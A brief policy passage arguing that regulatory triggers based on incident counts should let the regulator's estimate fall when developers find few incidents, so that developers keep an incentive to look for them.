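Triggers need to allow the estimate to fall as well as rise. If developers find eight or fewer incidents in a year while searching as hard as before, the regulator should lower its estimate and consider relaxing the requirement. If the estimate could only rise, finding another incident could only hurt a developer, which would give it a reason to stop looking.
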